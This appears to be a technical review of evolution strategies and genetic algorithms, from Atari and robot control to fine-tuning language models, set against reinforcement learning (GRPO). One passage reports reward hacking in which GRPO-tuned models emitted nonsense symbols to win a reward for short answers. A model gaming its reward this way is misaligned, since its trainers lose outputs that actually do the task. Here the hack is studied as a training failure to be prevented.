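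Random search beat DQN on three games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six, so some of these games were evidently easier than the scores of the gradient methods had suggested. In Frostbite, one random network jumped back and forth across moving ice floes until it had built an igloo, then went inside to collect the reward. Its median score over 200 starts was 3,170, about four times DQN's average. Selection still helped, because the genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13 games, nine of them by a statistically significant margin. Its scores also rose on every game when Such and colleagues ran it six times longer.

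It was also fast, taking about four hours per run on one desktop computer with four graphics processors (GPUs), compared with seven to ten days for DQN.

The genetic algorithm was much less efficient on Humanoid, a simulated robot that has to learn to walk. It needed about 1,500 generations to pass a score of 6,000, the usual threshold for a solution, while an evolution strategy needed about 100. Such and colleagues could not explain the difference.

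A genetic algorithm only has to rank its candidates, so it can rank them by something other than reward. Such and colleagues demonstrated this in another maze, where selecting robots by how close they got to the goal left them stuck in a dead end. They then selected by novelty, the average distance between a robot's final position and the 25 nearest final positions of other robots. With this change alone, the algorithm reached the goal.

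### The evolution-strategy update

An evolution strategy starts with one list of weights, θ. In each round it draws *n* lists of random numbers, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, and runs the network with each altered set of weights, θ + *s* *e*ᵢ. If *F* is the score, the new weights are

θ_new = θ + (*a* / (*n* *s*)) × Σ *F*(θ + *s* *e*ᵢ) *e*ᵢ

where *a* sets the size of the step. Each random list counts in proportion to its score, so the weights move towards the perturbations that did well.

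A case with one weight, *t*, is small enough to check by hand. Let *F*(*t*) = −(*t* − 3)², which is highest at *t* = 3. Start at *t* = 0 with *s* = 0.5, and use *e* = +1 and *e* = −1. The trials score *F*(0.5) = −6.25 and *F*(−0.5) = −12.25. The sum is

(−6.25 × 1) + (−12.25 × −1) = 6

and dividing by *n* *s* = 2 × 0.5 = 1 leaves an estimated slope of 6. Calculus gives the same answer, −2(0 − 3) = 6. With *a* = 0.1, *t* moves to 0.6 and the score rises from −9 to −5.76.

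The estimate depends on having both trials. With only the *e* = +1 trial, it would be −6.25 / 0.5 = −12.5, and the update would move *t* away from 3, even though that trial scored better than the starting point. Salimans, Ho and colleagues therefore tested every perturbation in both directions in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which makes the estimate less noisy. They also replaced the raw scores with ranks so that one extreme result could not dominate an update. They kept *s* fixed, whereas CMA-ES adjusts the shape of its random draws during the search.

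### The average score of a neighbourhood

The slope in the example was exact because *F* is a quadratic. In general, an evolution strategy raises the average score of the perturbed networks around θ, which is a different function from *F*. That average need not include the score of θ itself.

Suppose one setting of a weight scores 10, but the score drops to 0 if the weight shifts by 0.5 in either direction. Another setting scores 8 and drops only to 7 under the same shifts. The second setting has the higher average over those shifts, 7 compared with 0, but a genetic algorithm that found the first setting would keep it as its elite.

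Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, studied this effect on two-parameter landscapes. One landscape was a ring of high scores around a hole with a score of zero. With large perturbations, the evolution strategy settled in the hole because most of its perturbed copies landed on the ring. A network that will be used without perturbations therefore needs to be tested without them. No perturbation size was best on every landscape. On a path that narrowed towards the highest scores, large perturbations stopped the search early, while ordinary gradient-following reached them. But large perturbations carried the search across a gap with no slope, where gradient-following stopped.

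They then looked for the effect in Humanoid controllers with about 167,000 weights. They compared controllers that scored about 6,000 and had been trained by an evolution strategy, the genetic algorithm or TRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that follows gradients. For each of ten controllers per method, they made 1,000 copies with random noise added to the weights and divided the copies' median score by the original's. The evolution strategy's controllers kept significantly more of their score than the others, even when the genetic algorithm's controllers received only the much smaller noise used in their own evolution (*s* = 0.00224, compared with 0.02).

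Lehman and colleagues suggested that this tolerance of changes to the weights might extend to noise in the environment or to new opponents, but they tested neither. The tolerance is therefore not yet a reason to expect an evolution strategy to produce a better generalist.

Averaging can also hurt. In the maze experiment, the evolution strategy got stuck near a narrow corridor in eight of ten runs, well before the dead end that trapped the genetic algorithm. Such and colleagues believe this happened because too many of its perturbed copies hit the walls. Even if a few got further along the corridor, the average score there was lower, so the update did not move in that direction.

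The size of the effect depends on *s* and on the size of the network. Adding noise of size *s* to each of *d* weights moves the whole network a distance of about *s*√*d*. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that if *s* shrinks faster than 1/√*d* as networks grow, the update becomes the ordinary gradient for a wide class of scores, and the preference for tolerant weights disappears. If *s* shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even on some smooth functions. A very large network tuned by an evolution strategy is therefore not necessarily tolerant of disturbance, and any claim that it is must include the noise size.

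### Spreading the work over many processors

Salimans and colleagues also found a way to run an evolution strategy on many processors at once with little communication between them. Every processor had the random seeds of all the others, so after a trial it had to send only one number, the score. Each processor could then rebuild every perturbation and calculate the same update. Policy gradient methods have to exchange a number for every weight.

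With this arrangement, a Humanoid controller that took about 11 hours to train on an 18-core machine took 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. On Atari, one hour of training on 720 cores gave better results than those published for one day of A3C training in 23 games, and worse results in 28. The method used by Salimans and colleagues needed 3 to 10 times as much game experience as A3C to match its final performance on most games, but each game took about a third as much computation because the program only had to run the network forwards.

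They also explained why an evolution strategy is attractive for long tasks with late rewards, particularly if nobody has a good way to estimate partway through how well the agent is doing. A policy-gradient method adds randomness to every action, so the noise in its estimate grows with the length of the episode. An evolution strategy avoids this growth by adding randomness only once, to the weights. Reinforcement learning can reduce the problem by discounting distant rewards, but this biases the estimate if actions have lasting effects. As a check, Salimans and colleagues varied how often the agent could act in the game Pong, and the learning curves were almost the same at all four settings.

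### EGGROLL and low-rank perturbations

The 2017 method ran on CPUs. Language models run on GPUs, which are fast when they can apply the same weights to many inputs. An evolution strategy with a million perturbations has a million different sets of weights, so the GPU spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory.

Sarkar and colleagues avoid this with EGGROLL, which builds each perturbation from far fewer random numbers. If a network layer stores its weights in a matrix with *p* rows and *q* columns, a normal perturbation needs *p* × *q* random numbers. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws a column *A* of *p* numbers and a column *B* of *q* numbers, then multiplies each number in *A* by each number in *B* to fill in the perturbation. For example, *A* = (1, −1) and *B* = (2, 3) give a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (−2, −3). Such a matrix has rank one because all its rows are multiples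 of a single row. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, this form needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

The saving carries over to running the network. For an input *x*,

(*W* + *s* *A* *B*ᵀ) *x* = *W* *x* + *s* *A* (*B*ᵀ *x*)

The GPU can calculate *W* *x* for the whole population with the same weights, and the second term, which differs for each member, adds little work. For models with billions of weights and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster, up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model.

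Each perturbation is a rank-one matrix, but the update is a weighted sum of many different ones, so with enough of them it can change the weights in any direction. Sarkar and colleagues tested EGGROLL in 16 reinforcement-learning environments and found it about as good as the 2017 method in seven, better in seven and worse in two.

Their most unusual experiment trained a language model from scratch without backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients in a neural network. The model was a recurrent network with six layers of width 256 that predicted text one character at a time. It stored its weights as 8-bit whole numbers and had no activation functions, the non-linear steps that most networks apply between layers. For non-linearity, it relied instead on the clipping of results too large for 8 bits.

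The researchers varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 and used 16 sequences of text for every update. The largest population reached a test error of 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better. A Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, reached 3.58 when trained by backpropagation with the same number of layers, width and amount of text per step. A population of two did much worse than the large ones.

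The largest population fitted on a single GPU but needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer. The two models also differed in architecture and number format, so the 0.18-bit difference does not isolate the effect of the search method. The experiment shows that an evolution strategy can train this kind of model stably and that a large amount of extra computation can make up for limited text. EGGROLL can also fine-tune existing language models of up to 14 billion parameters, as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

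### How much accuracy the shortcut costs

A rank-one perturbation can reach only a tiny part of the space of possible changes, so its success needed some explanation. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how much noise it adds. They assumed that the score changes in a straight line close to the current weights. For *n* perturbations, each tested in both directions, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient, divided by the squared length of the true gradient, is

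[*p* *q* + 1 + 2(*p* + *q* + 1)/*r*] / *n*

where *r* is the rank. The first part, *p* *q* + 1, is the noise of a normal evolution strategy, and the rest is the price of low rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank one, these are 16,777,217 and 16,386, so the shortcut adds only 0.098%. In small matrices it costs more. For 16 × 16 blocks of a language model, the formula predicts 25.7% extra error, and Kaya and Hashemi measured 26.4%.

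Low rank can also change the average direction of the update. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a function on which a rank-one search moves away from a maximum, while a rank-two search moves towards it. But the average direction is exactly right on any quadratic, and in the language-model blocks it stayed close to the backpropagation gradient at every rank they tested. Raising the rank from one to eight did not reliably improve reward and made each update 12–25% slower. Noise size had a much larger effect. Increasing *s* from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the reward by 70–100% in their smaller models.

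They also reduced the number of trials needed for each random direction, a change unrelated to rank. EGGROLL tests each direction twice, once forwards and once backwards, so that it can compare the two scores. Their variant, LOO-ROLL (LOO stands for "leave one out"), tests each direction once and subtracts the average score of all the other members of the population from that direction's score.

In the one-weight example, suppose the two draws had been *e* = 1 and *e* = 2, with scores of −6.25 and −4. Without the subtraction, the estimated slope is −6.25 − 8 = −14.25, which has the wrong sign. Subtracting the other trial's score from each gives −2.25 and +2.25, and the estimate becomes −2.25 + 4.5 = 2.25. This is still well below the true slope of 6, but *t* now moves towards the maximum.

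For the same number of trials, LOO-ROLL roughly halved the squared error of the update. Surprisingly, this made little difference to the models, whose results were statistically indistinguishable in 13 of 14 comparisons. LOO-ROLL helped when it used the saved trials for more updates. In equal time, it did significantly better in 11 of the 14 settings, or nine after correction for the number of tests. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 65.9% to 80.0%.

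Kaya and Hashemi kept EGGROLL's number of directions fixed in the equal-time runs. Since halving the error mattered so little, using fewer directions and updating more often might close part of the gap.

### When gradients remain cheaper

Backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight in one backward pass, while an evolution strategy has to infer those slopes from one number per trial. For a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, Kaya and Hashemi's formula gives a squared error 16 times the squared length of the gradient, even with 2²⁰ directions, or about two million trials. Training can still make progress, because errors from successive updates partly cancel and many of them lie in directions that hardly affect the score. Salimans and colleagues make the related point that giving a model every input twice doubles its number of weights but makes the problem no harder for an evolution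 strategy once the noise and step size have been adjusted.

The disadvantage is clearest when the training data already provide detailed feedback. A language model learning to predict text gets an error for every character, and backpropagation can use all of these errors. The factor of 180 comes from such a task. Gradients are the obvious choice for these tasks unless the model contains parts that block them, such as very coarse number formats or calls to an outside program.

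When an agent gets only occasional rewards, the gap is smaller and depends on the task. Salimans and colleagues measured how much experience an evolution strategy needed to match TRPO's final score on six simulated robot tasks. It needed less than TRPO on three, slightly more on one, and seven to eight times as much on the two hardest, which involved hopping and walking. The gap was wider still on Humanoid. In the runs that Lehman and colleagues analysed, the genetic algorithm used 62.5 million episodes and the evolution strategy used one million, while TRPO used only 21.5 million individual time steps. The evolution strategy's episodes would have had to average about 22 steps to match TRPO's total. A gradient method is usually the better starting point when each trial takes a lot of time or money, as with a physical robot. Evolution makes more sense when trials can be simulated quickly on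 many processors.

An evolution strategy is a more sensible choice than a genetic algorithm for a large network of fixed shape, particularly when episodes are long and rewards come late. It needed far fewer trials on Humanoid, and EGGROLL makes it practical on GPUs.

A genetic algorithm suits problems where averaging is meaningless or harmful. NEAT, for example, evolves the shapes of its networks as well as their weights, and networks with different shapes have no simple average. A genetic algorithm can also keep a rare success that only precise weights produce, and it can select for novelty when following the reward leads to a dead end. It is simple enough to try first on short tasks that need little compute. Running random search alongside it takes little extra compute and shows whether the task needs selection.

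## What evolution strategies change in a language model, compared with reinforcement learning

A pretrained language model can already translate, write code and answer questions on many subjects. Fine-tuning it on arithmetic puzzles, with either evolution strategies (ES) or reinforcement learning, rewards only puzzle performance, so training gets no signal if the model becomes worse at translation. Most comparisons use one reinforcement-learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). ES and GRPO often reach similar scores on the trained task, but they change the rest of the model differently, and studies from 2026 disagree about how much damage ES does.

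### Varying the answers or varying the weights

GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Backpropagation then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

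ES scores perturbed copies of the whole model. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies per update, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks used 10,000 or more. They standardised the 30 scores as GRPO does. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so differences in score came from the weights and not from random sampling of answers.

### Accuracy on the trained task

Qiu and colleagues released their study in September 2025, revised it in February 2026 and presented it at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Six of the nine authors work at the AI lab of Cognizant, a company that promotes the method, and the other three worked on the study as interns there.

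Researchers compared evolution strategies (ES) with reinforcement learning by fine-tuning all the weights of seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. ES had the highest accuracy with every model. It reached 66.8% with the largest Qwen model, versus 57.5% for the best reinforcement-learning variant, and 61.2% with the largest Llama, versus 51.3%. The researchers used the same ES settings for every model but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each.

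The two methods' results were closer in competition mathematics. On the MATH500 test, ES raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 53.0% to between 76.6% and 80.6%, depending on the checkpoint (a saved stage of training). Three published reinforcement-learning models scored between 78.0% and 80.6%.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code on two small models and four tasks, with 200 training examples per task. GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. They describe the gap as 3 to 4 points, but with Llama on Countdown it was 22. Two models appear in both studies:

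| Model | Study | ES on Countdown | Best reinforcement-learning result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For Llama, Abdi and colleagues' ES score is close to the earlier study's, but their reinforcement-learning score is more than double. They report peak accuracy on their validation problems, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a difference this large suggests that reinforcement learning in the earlier study was far from its best with this model.

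The comparison also depends on how much computation each method uses. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and yes-or-no reading questions. After 300 updates per task, ES scored higher than GRPO on all four, with 78.6% against 74.5% on Countdown, but they estimate that it used 11 times as much computation. After 100 updates, using 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, ES scored 68.1% on chemistry against GRPO's 74.9%.

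In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared ES with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using the same estimated computation for each. They trained three models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and GRPO did better with all three. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 70.3% to 78.1% with GRPO and to 73.2% with ES. ES lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 91.8% to 91.0%. GRPO is therefore probably the better choice for single-answer accuracy when the amount of computation is fixed.

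### Consistency and reward hacking

The strongest evidence for ES in the study by Qiu and colleagues concerns side effects. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for short answers, without scoring whether the answers were right. They then measured how far its behaviour had moved from the original model's using the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs and is zero if those probabilities match. If a model used to choose each of two answers half the time and now chooses one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

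On this task, GRPO needed an explicit penalty on the divergence to avoid reward hacking. With no penalty or a very small one, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols instead of words. ES had no penalty and never produced such strings. In its highest-reward setting, ES had an average reward of 0.919 and a divergence of 0.81, while the best GRPO setting without hacking had a reward of 0.911 and a divergence of 1.59. ES rewards also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation over four runs of 0.004 to 0.008, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

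Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to where each method adds randomness. GRPO adds it at every token, so it has many chances to hit on a symbol that happens to score well. ES adds it to the weights and favours weights whose neighbours also score well. They argue that a hack usually has few nearby weights that score well. This gives no protection against a hack that survives small changes to the weights, such as answering every question with "yes" when only length counts. The experiment also covered only one task and one model, with four runs per setting. They also suggest that models tuned with ES are less likely to lose ethical guardrails, but they did not test this.

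### The first evidence of forgetting

In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues tested how ES and GRPO affect abilities outside the training task. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with each method and tested it during training on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Under ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 updates. HellaSwag accuracy kept falling beyond that point and ended about 10% below its best value, while under GRPO it stayed stable.

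They linked the forgetting to the size and spread of the weight changes. After 500 updates, the ES model was about a thousand times farther from its starting weights than the GRPO model. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost untouched (changed by less than a millionth), whereas ES altered most of them. This is a correlation in one model, trained on one task and checked on one benchmark, so it cannot show that the distance caused the forgetting.

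### A random walk through the weights

Hoy and colleagues explained in April 2026 why ES moves so far. Most of a model's weights have little effect on how well it solves Countdown. A perturbation to such a weight is unrelated to the score, but the update includes it anyway. With 30 copies these irrelevant perturbations only partly cancel, so each update pushes the weight a little way in a random direction. If all the weights were irrelevant, the expected squared distance from the start would be

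α² *T* *d* / *N*

where α is the step size, *T* the number of updates, *d* the number of weights and *N* the population size.

The evolution strategies runs used α = 0.00075 and *N* = 30, so a typical weight moves by 0.00075 / √30 = 0.000137 per update. Random steps partly cancel, so after 100 updates the weight has moved only ten times as far, or 0.00137. Over 4.02 billion weights, the total distance is 0.00137 × √(4.02 billion), or about 87. The measured distance was 87.3. After four tasks and 400 updates, the formula gives 174, and the measured distance was 173. The corresponding distances for GRPO were 1.0 and 1.8.

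Nearly all of the change in the weights is thus what chance would produce, and only a tiny part improves the score. The ES and GRPO changes are almost at right angles to each other. Yet mixtures of the two models' weights also performed well on the trained tasks, so no region of bad weights separates the models.

The formula also explains why HellaSwag scores kept falling after Countdown scores had levelled off. Once the 30 copies score almost equally, dividing by their small standard deviation scales the remaining differences back up to their earlier size, so the updates stay about as large as before even though the scores now provide little information for improving the model.

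This drift is harmless up to a point. Hoy and colleagues moved the original model in random directions and found that its general abilities declined much as they did along the ES direction, so the loss seems to depend mainly on how far the model moves. GRPO's direction was more harmful per unit of distance, but GRPO moves the model only about a hundredth as far as ES does.

They then trained the Qwen3 model on the four tasks in sequence. With 300 ES updates per task, accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply, so they used 100 instead. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES but rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a length limit, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

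Even with 100 updates, training with ES on new tasks sometimes reduced accuracy on an earlier one. Average Countdown accuracy over three runs fell from 74.5% just after training on Countdown to 64.9% after training on the other three tasks, though the runs differed widely. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3%. With GRPO, Countdown accuracy did not fall in either case.

These measurements also help to explain the low KL divergence that Qiu and colleagues found. They measured it on the task they trained on, and a model can stay close to its original behaviour on the training prompts while changing elsewhere. On Countdown, Hoy and colleagues also found a lower divergence for ES (about 0.21) than for GRPO (about 0.38). But when they trained on mathematics, the model's chemistry answers shifted by 0.31 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO (medians of three runs).

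### Little forgetting with more data and smaller steps

Ba and colleagues (August 2026) argue that large weight changes don't necessarily cause forgetting. They think Abdi and colleagues probably saw overfitting, in which a model adapts to a small set of training problems at the expense of everything else. The weights of their own ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as those of the GRPO models, but the ES models kept most of their other abilities.

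Ba and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with two passes through GSM8K, then tested them on common-sense questions, multi-step factual questions, Countdown, graduate-level science and programming. Under ES, average single-answer accuracy on these five tasks changed by 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points, respectively. A fourth model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained on harder mathematics, gained 1.1 points on four non-mathematical tests. There was no broad collapse, but GRPO did better by this measure, with gains of 0.7, 2.3, 0.9 and 2.7 points across the four models. Ba and colleagues say that ES beat GRPO on held-out tasks, but that result depends on giving each model up to 32 attempts.

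They also tested which weight changes improved performance on the trained task by undoing the smallest ones. After they had reversed between 62% and 79% of the changes, all four models scored within half a point of the full ES version. When they reversed more than 90%, the two smaller GSM8K models lost part or most of their gains. The test is uninformative for Qwen2.5-7B, which had not improved. For the others, it shows that much of the drift is unnecessary for the gains and that a user could remove it after training. The test covered only the trained task, so it is unknown whether removing the drift would restore lost abilities.

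### Broader coverage over many attempts

When a model will answer only once, its first answer has to be good, but when it proposes many proofs or programs to an automatic checker, only one of them has to be right. Pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, measures performance in the second case.

Suppose a test has two problems. One model always solves the first and never the second, so its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 50%. Another model solves each problem 40% of the time, so its pass@1 is 40%, but its pass@16 is 1 − 0.6¹⁶, or 99.97%. GRPO can push a model towards the first model's pattern because it raises the probability of answers that already succeed.

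GRPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's average pass@1 over six tasks from 44.1% to 47.1% but lowered its average pass@32 from 78.6% to 77.0%. ES raised both averages, to 45.9% and 80.4%. Across the three models trained on GSM8K, GRPO scored below the original model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons.

Llama's gain on the graduate-level science test, where ES raised pass@32 from 90.4% to 95.5%, could simply reflect more varied guessing. The test offers four options, so a random guesser would pick the right one at least once in 32 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. Programming is a better check because random code almost never works. ES raised pass@32 on programming only slightly, from 83.7% to 84.1%, while GRPO lowered it to 79.8%. On this evidence, ES mostly preserves coverage and adds little to it.

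Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, ES usually matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more. With enough attempts, the original model overtook the Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning, but not the ES models. All seven authors work at Cognizant and Ba and colleagues do not, so the agreement between the two groups makes the result more credible.

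Ba and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If two models solve a problem with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, at least one will succeed 91% of the time, while two attempts by a model with the average probability, 0.5, succeed 75% of the time. A varied population therefore solves more problems than its average member would in the same number of attempts. But ES produces a single final model, and their proof that this model keeps the benefit depends on conditions that may not hold in practice.

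### Why the studies disagree about forgetting

The three studies that tested for forgetting differed in almost every setting that could affect it.

| | Abdi and colleagues | Hoy and colleagues | Ba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B | Four models, 1.5B to 7B |
| Training | 200 Countdown problems | Four tasks in sequence, 200 problems each | One or two passes through a large set of mathematics problems |
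| ES distance relative to GRPO | About 1,000 times | 87 to 107 times (Qwen3) | 41 to 44 times |
| Other abilities under ES | HellaSwag down about 10% | MMLU −3.7 points, IFEval +2.2 (Qwen3) | Average from −0.5 to +1.4 points |
| Other abilities under GRPO | Stable | MMLU +0.8 points, IFEval −1.3 (Qwen3) | Average from +0.7 to +2.7 points |

Repeated training on the same problems is one possible explanation. Hoy and colleagues used all 200 problems in every update, so the model trained on each problem 100 or 300 times, compared with once or twice in the study by Ba and colleagues. But overfitting to the problems cannot be the full explanation. In Hoy and colleagues' single-task runs, 300 updates gave better results on new problems of the same kind than 100 did, yet when the model trained on tasks in sequence, 300 updates reduced performance on earlier tasks more.

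Step size is the other obvious candidate. Ba and colleagues used α = 0.00025, a third of Hoy and colleagues' value, with a population of 32. By the random-walk formula, this gives about a tenth of the squared distance per update that Hoy and colleagues' settings give. Ba and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with drift doing little harm until it passes some limit, which their runs may not have reached.

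The choice of tests may also matter. Ba and colleagues used neither HellaSwag nor MMLU, and Hoy and colleagues found a loss on one benchmark and a gain on another. Varying the number of training problems while holding the model, step size, number of updates and tests constant would help separate overfitting from drift, but none of the three studies did this.

### What to measure when using ES

The random-walk formula lets a user estimate the drift before training starts. Halving the step size cuts the squared distance per update to a quarter, and doubling the population cuts that squared distance in half. Ba and colleagues found that 16 copies did nearly as well as 64 for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but by the formula, a model trained with 16 copies drifts twice as far in the same number of updates.

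Distance is only a warning sign, so whoever trains the model also has to test abilities that the score leaves out, both on the original model and on checkpoints throughout training. These tests should cover knowledge, instruction-following and any task the model learned earlier. KL divergence is more informative when measured on unrelated prompts than on the training prompts. Training should stop when the target score levels off, because the model keeps drifting after that. Several runs are necessary because Hoy and colleagues' results varied so much from run to run. Pass@1 matters most if users will see one answer, and pass@*k* matters most if a reliable checker can pick out the correct answer from several.

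Safety behaviour should be tested separately. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning in general can weaken it along with other abilities. In that study, mixing pretraining data back into training greatly reduced forgetting, and penalising KL divergence on those data worked even better. An ES user could subtract such a penalty from each copy's score, but the comparisons of ES and GRPO described here did not include this penalty.

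## Choosing the tasks: how many, how related, and whether they change

When Abdi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Countdown alone, its HellaSwag score could fall without affecting the update. Adding a task to the fitness measure protects the ability that the task tests, but a general agent should also cope with tasks it wasn't selected on. Experiments since 1990 have tested how this depends on the number of tasks and what they have in common, and some have changed the tasks during evolution.

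### How many tasks it takes to evolve a learning rule

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, measured the effect of number directly. He evolved the small learning rule mentioned earlier, which changes every weight in a network by the same formula:

Δ*w* = *k*₀(*k*₁*w* + *k*₂*a* + *k*₃*o* + *k*₄*t* + *k*₅*wa* + *k*₆*wo* + *k*₇*wt* + *k*₈*ao* + *k*₉*at* + *k*₁₀*ot*)

Here *w* is the current weight, *a* is the activity of the input neuron, *o* is the network's output and *t* is the correct output. The genome is a string of 35 bits. Five bits set the overall scale *k*₀, and each of the other coefficients has its own three bits, which set it to 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4.

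The networks had two to seven inputs and one output. In each task, a network had to learn to output 1 for some input patterns and 0 for others. One task was to report whether the fifth input was on, and another was to recognise a single pattern out of twelve. To score a rule on a task, the program created a network with random weights and went through the examples ten times, applying the rule after each example. It then measured the average error on the same examples and converted it to a percentage, with 50% for chance and 100% for perfect answers. A rule's fitness was its average score over all the tasks in use.

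Chalmers ran a genetic algorithm with 40 genomes for 1,000 generations, using 20 tasks drawn from a pool of 30. The best rules from ten runs scored between 79.2% and 98.3%, with an average of 92.3%. One run produced

Δ*w* = 4*a*(*t* − *o*)

which is a form of the delta rule, a standard method that people had already devised for such networks. If the correct output is 1 and the network outputs 0.3, the rule adds 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 to the weight of every input that is on. It leaves the other weights alone, and it changes nothing when the output is already right. Evolution found the delta rule in about a fifth of all runs. Chalmers had deliberately chosen a genome that could express it, so the search had to find the rule but did not have to invent its form.

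Chalmers then tested the evolved rules on the ten tasks left in the pool. The rules averaged 91.9%, almost the same as on the 20 tasks used in selection. Rules evolved on only one task scored 89.7% on that task and 53% on new ones, barely above chance. Scores on new tasks rose as he added tasks to selection, but stayed well below scores on the selection tasks until he used about ten.

The score on the selected tasks stayed near 90% throughout, so it was impossible to tell from that score alone whether a learning rule was general or worked on only one task.

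The pattern-recognition task shows how a rule can score well without learning. The correct output is 0 for 11 of its 12 patterns. A rule that lowers the weight of every active input, whatever the correct answer, soon makes the network output 0 every time, which scores about 92%. In another of Chalmers's tasks, eight of the twelve correct outputs are 1, and the same rule would score 33%. Its average over the two tasks is 62.5%, so selection on both would favour a rule that uses the correct answers. Chalmers describes the mechanisms that evolve for a single task as closer to the growth of an innate ability than to learning. (A related argument, taken up later, is that variety favours agents that search for solutions internally.)

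Ten tasks will not be enough for every kind of agent. The held-out tasks in this experiment closely resembled the ones used for selection, since all had one output and a solution that a single-layer network can represent. The genome could express at most 2³⁵ rules, or about 34 billion. A richer genome would have more ways to fit each of ten tasks separately, so it would probably need more tasks. Chalmers also tested each network on the patterns it had trained on, so the result concerns learning new tasks, not handling new patterns within a task.

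Chalmers's procedure can be used in other experiments. A researcher can hold back some tasks, increase the number used in selection and see when the scores on the two sets meet. Pedersen and colleagues used three tasks for their flexible networks, which would have been too few in Chalmers's experiment.

### Goals built from the same parts

Chalmers scored every genome on all the selected tasks in every generation. Another approach is to score genomes on one goal at a time and change the goal every so often. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) studied modularly varying goals, which change during evolution but always consist of the same kinds of sub-problem.

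Their main example was a logic circuit with four inputs, *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*, and one output. The genome describes how to wire together NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only if both of its inputs are 1. Fitness is the fraction of the 16 possible input combinations for which the circuit gives the right output. All the goals have the form

*u*(*x*, *y*, *w*, *z*) = *f*(*g*(*x*, *y*), *h*(*w*, *z*))

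so a circuit can process *x* and *y* in one part, *w* and *z* in another, and combine the two results in a third. This is a narrow family. Of the 65,536 possible functions of four binary inputs, only 520 have this form.

In one experiment, the goal moved at random among three members of the family:

- *G*₁ = (*x* XOR *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*)
- *G*₂ = (*x* EQ *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*)
- *G*₃ = (*x* XOR *y*) OR (*w* EQ *z*)

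XOR is true if its inputs differ, and EQ is true if they match. Each run lasted 100,000 generations, and the goal changed every 20. For comparison, other populations evolved towards *G*₁ throughout.

When the goal changes from *G*₁ to *G*₂, a perfect circuit's score drops to 50%, because the two goals disagree on eight of the 16 input combinations. Yet after a few thousand generations of changing goals, populations often recovered within a single generation, usually through one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved only towards *G*₁ needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to adapt.

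Parter and colleagues traced this speed to a few positions in the genome, which they call genetic triggers. In one circuit, changes at position 28 coincided with switches to *G*₃, and changes at position 31 with switches to *G*₂. The rest of the genome already encoded most of what each goal required.

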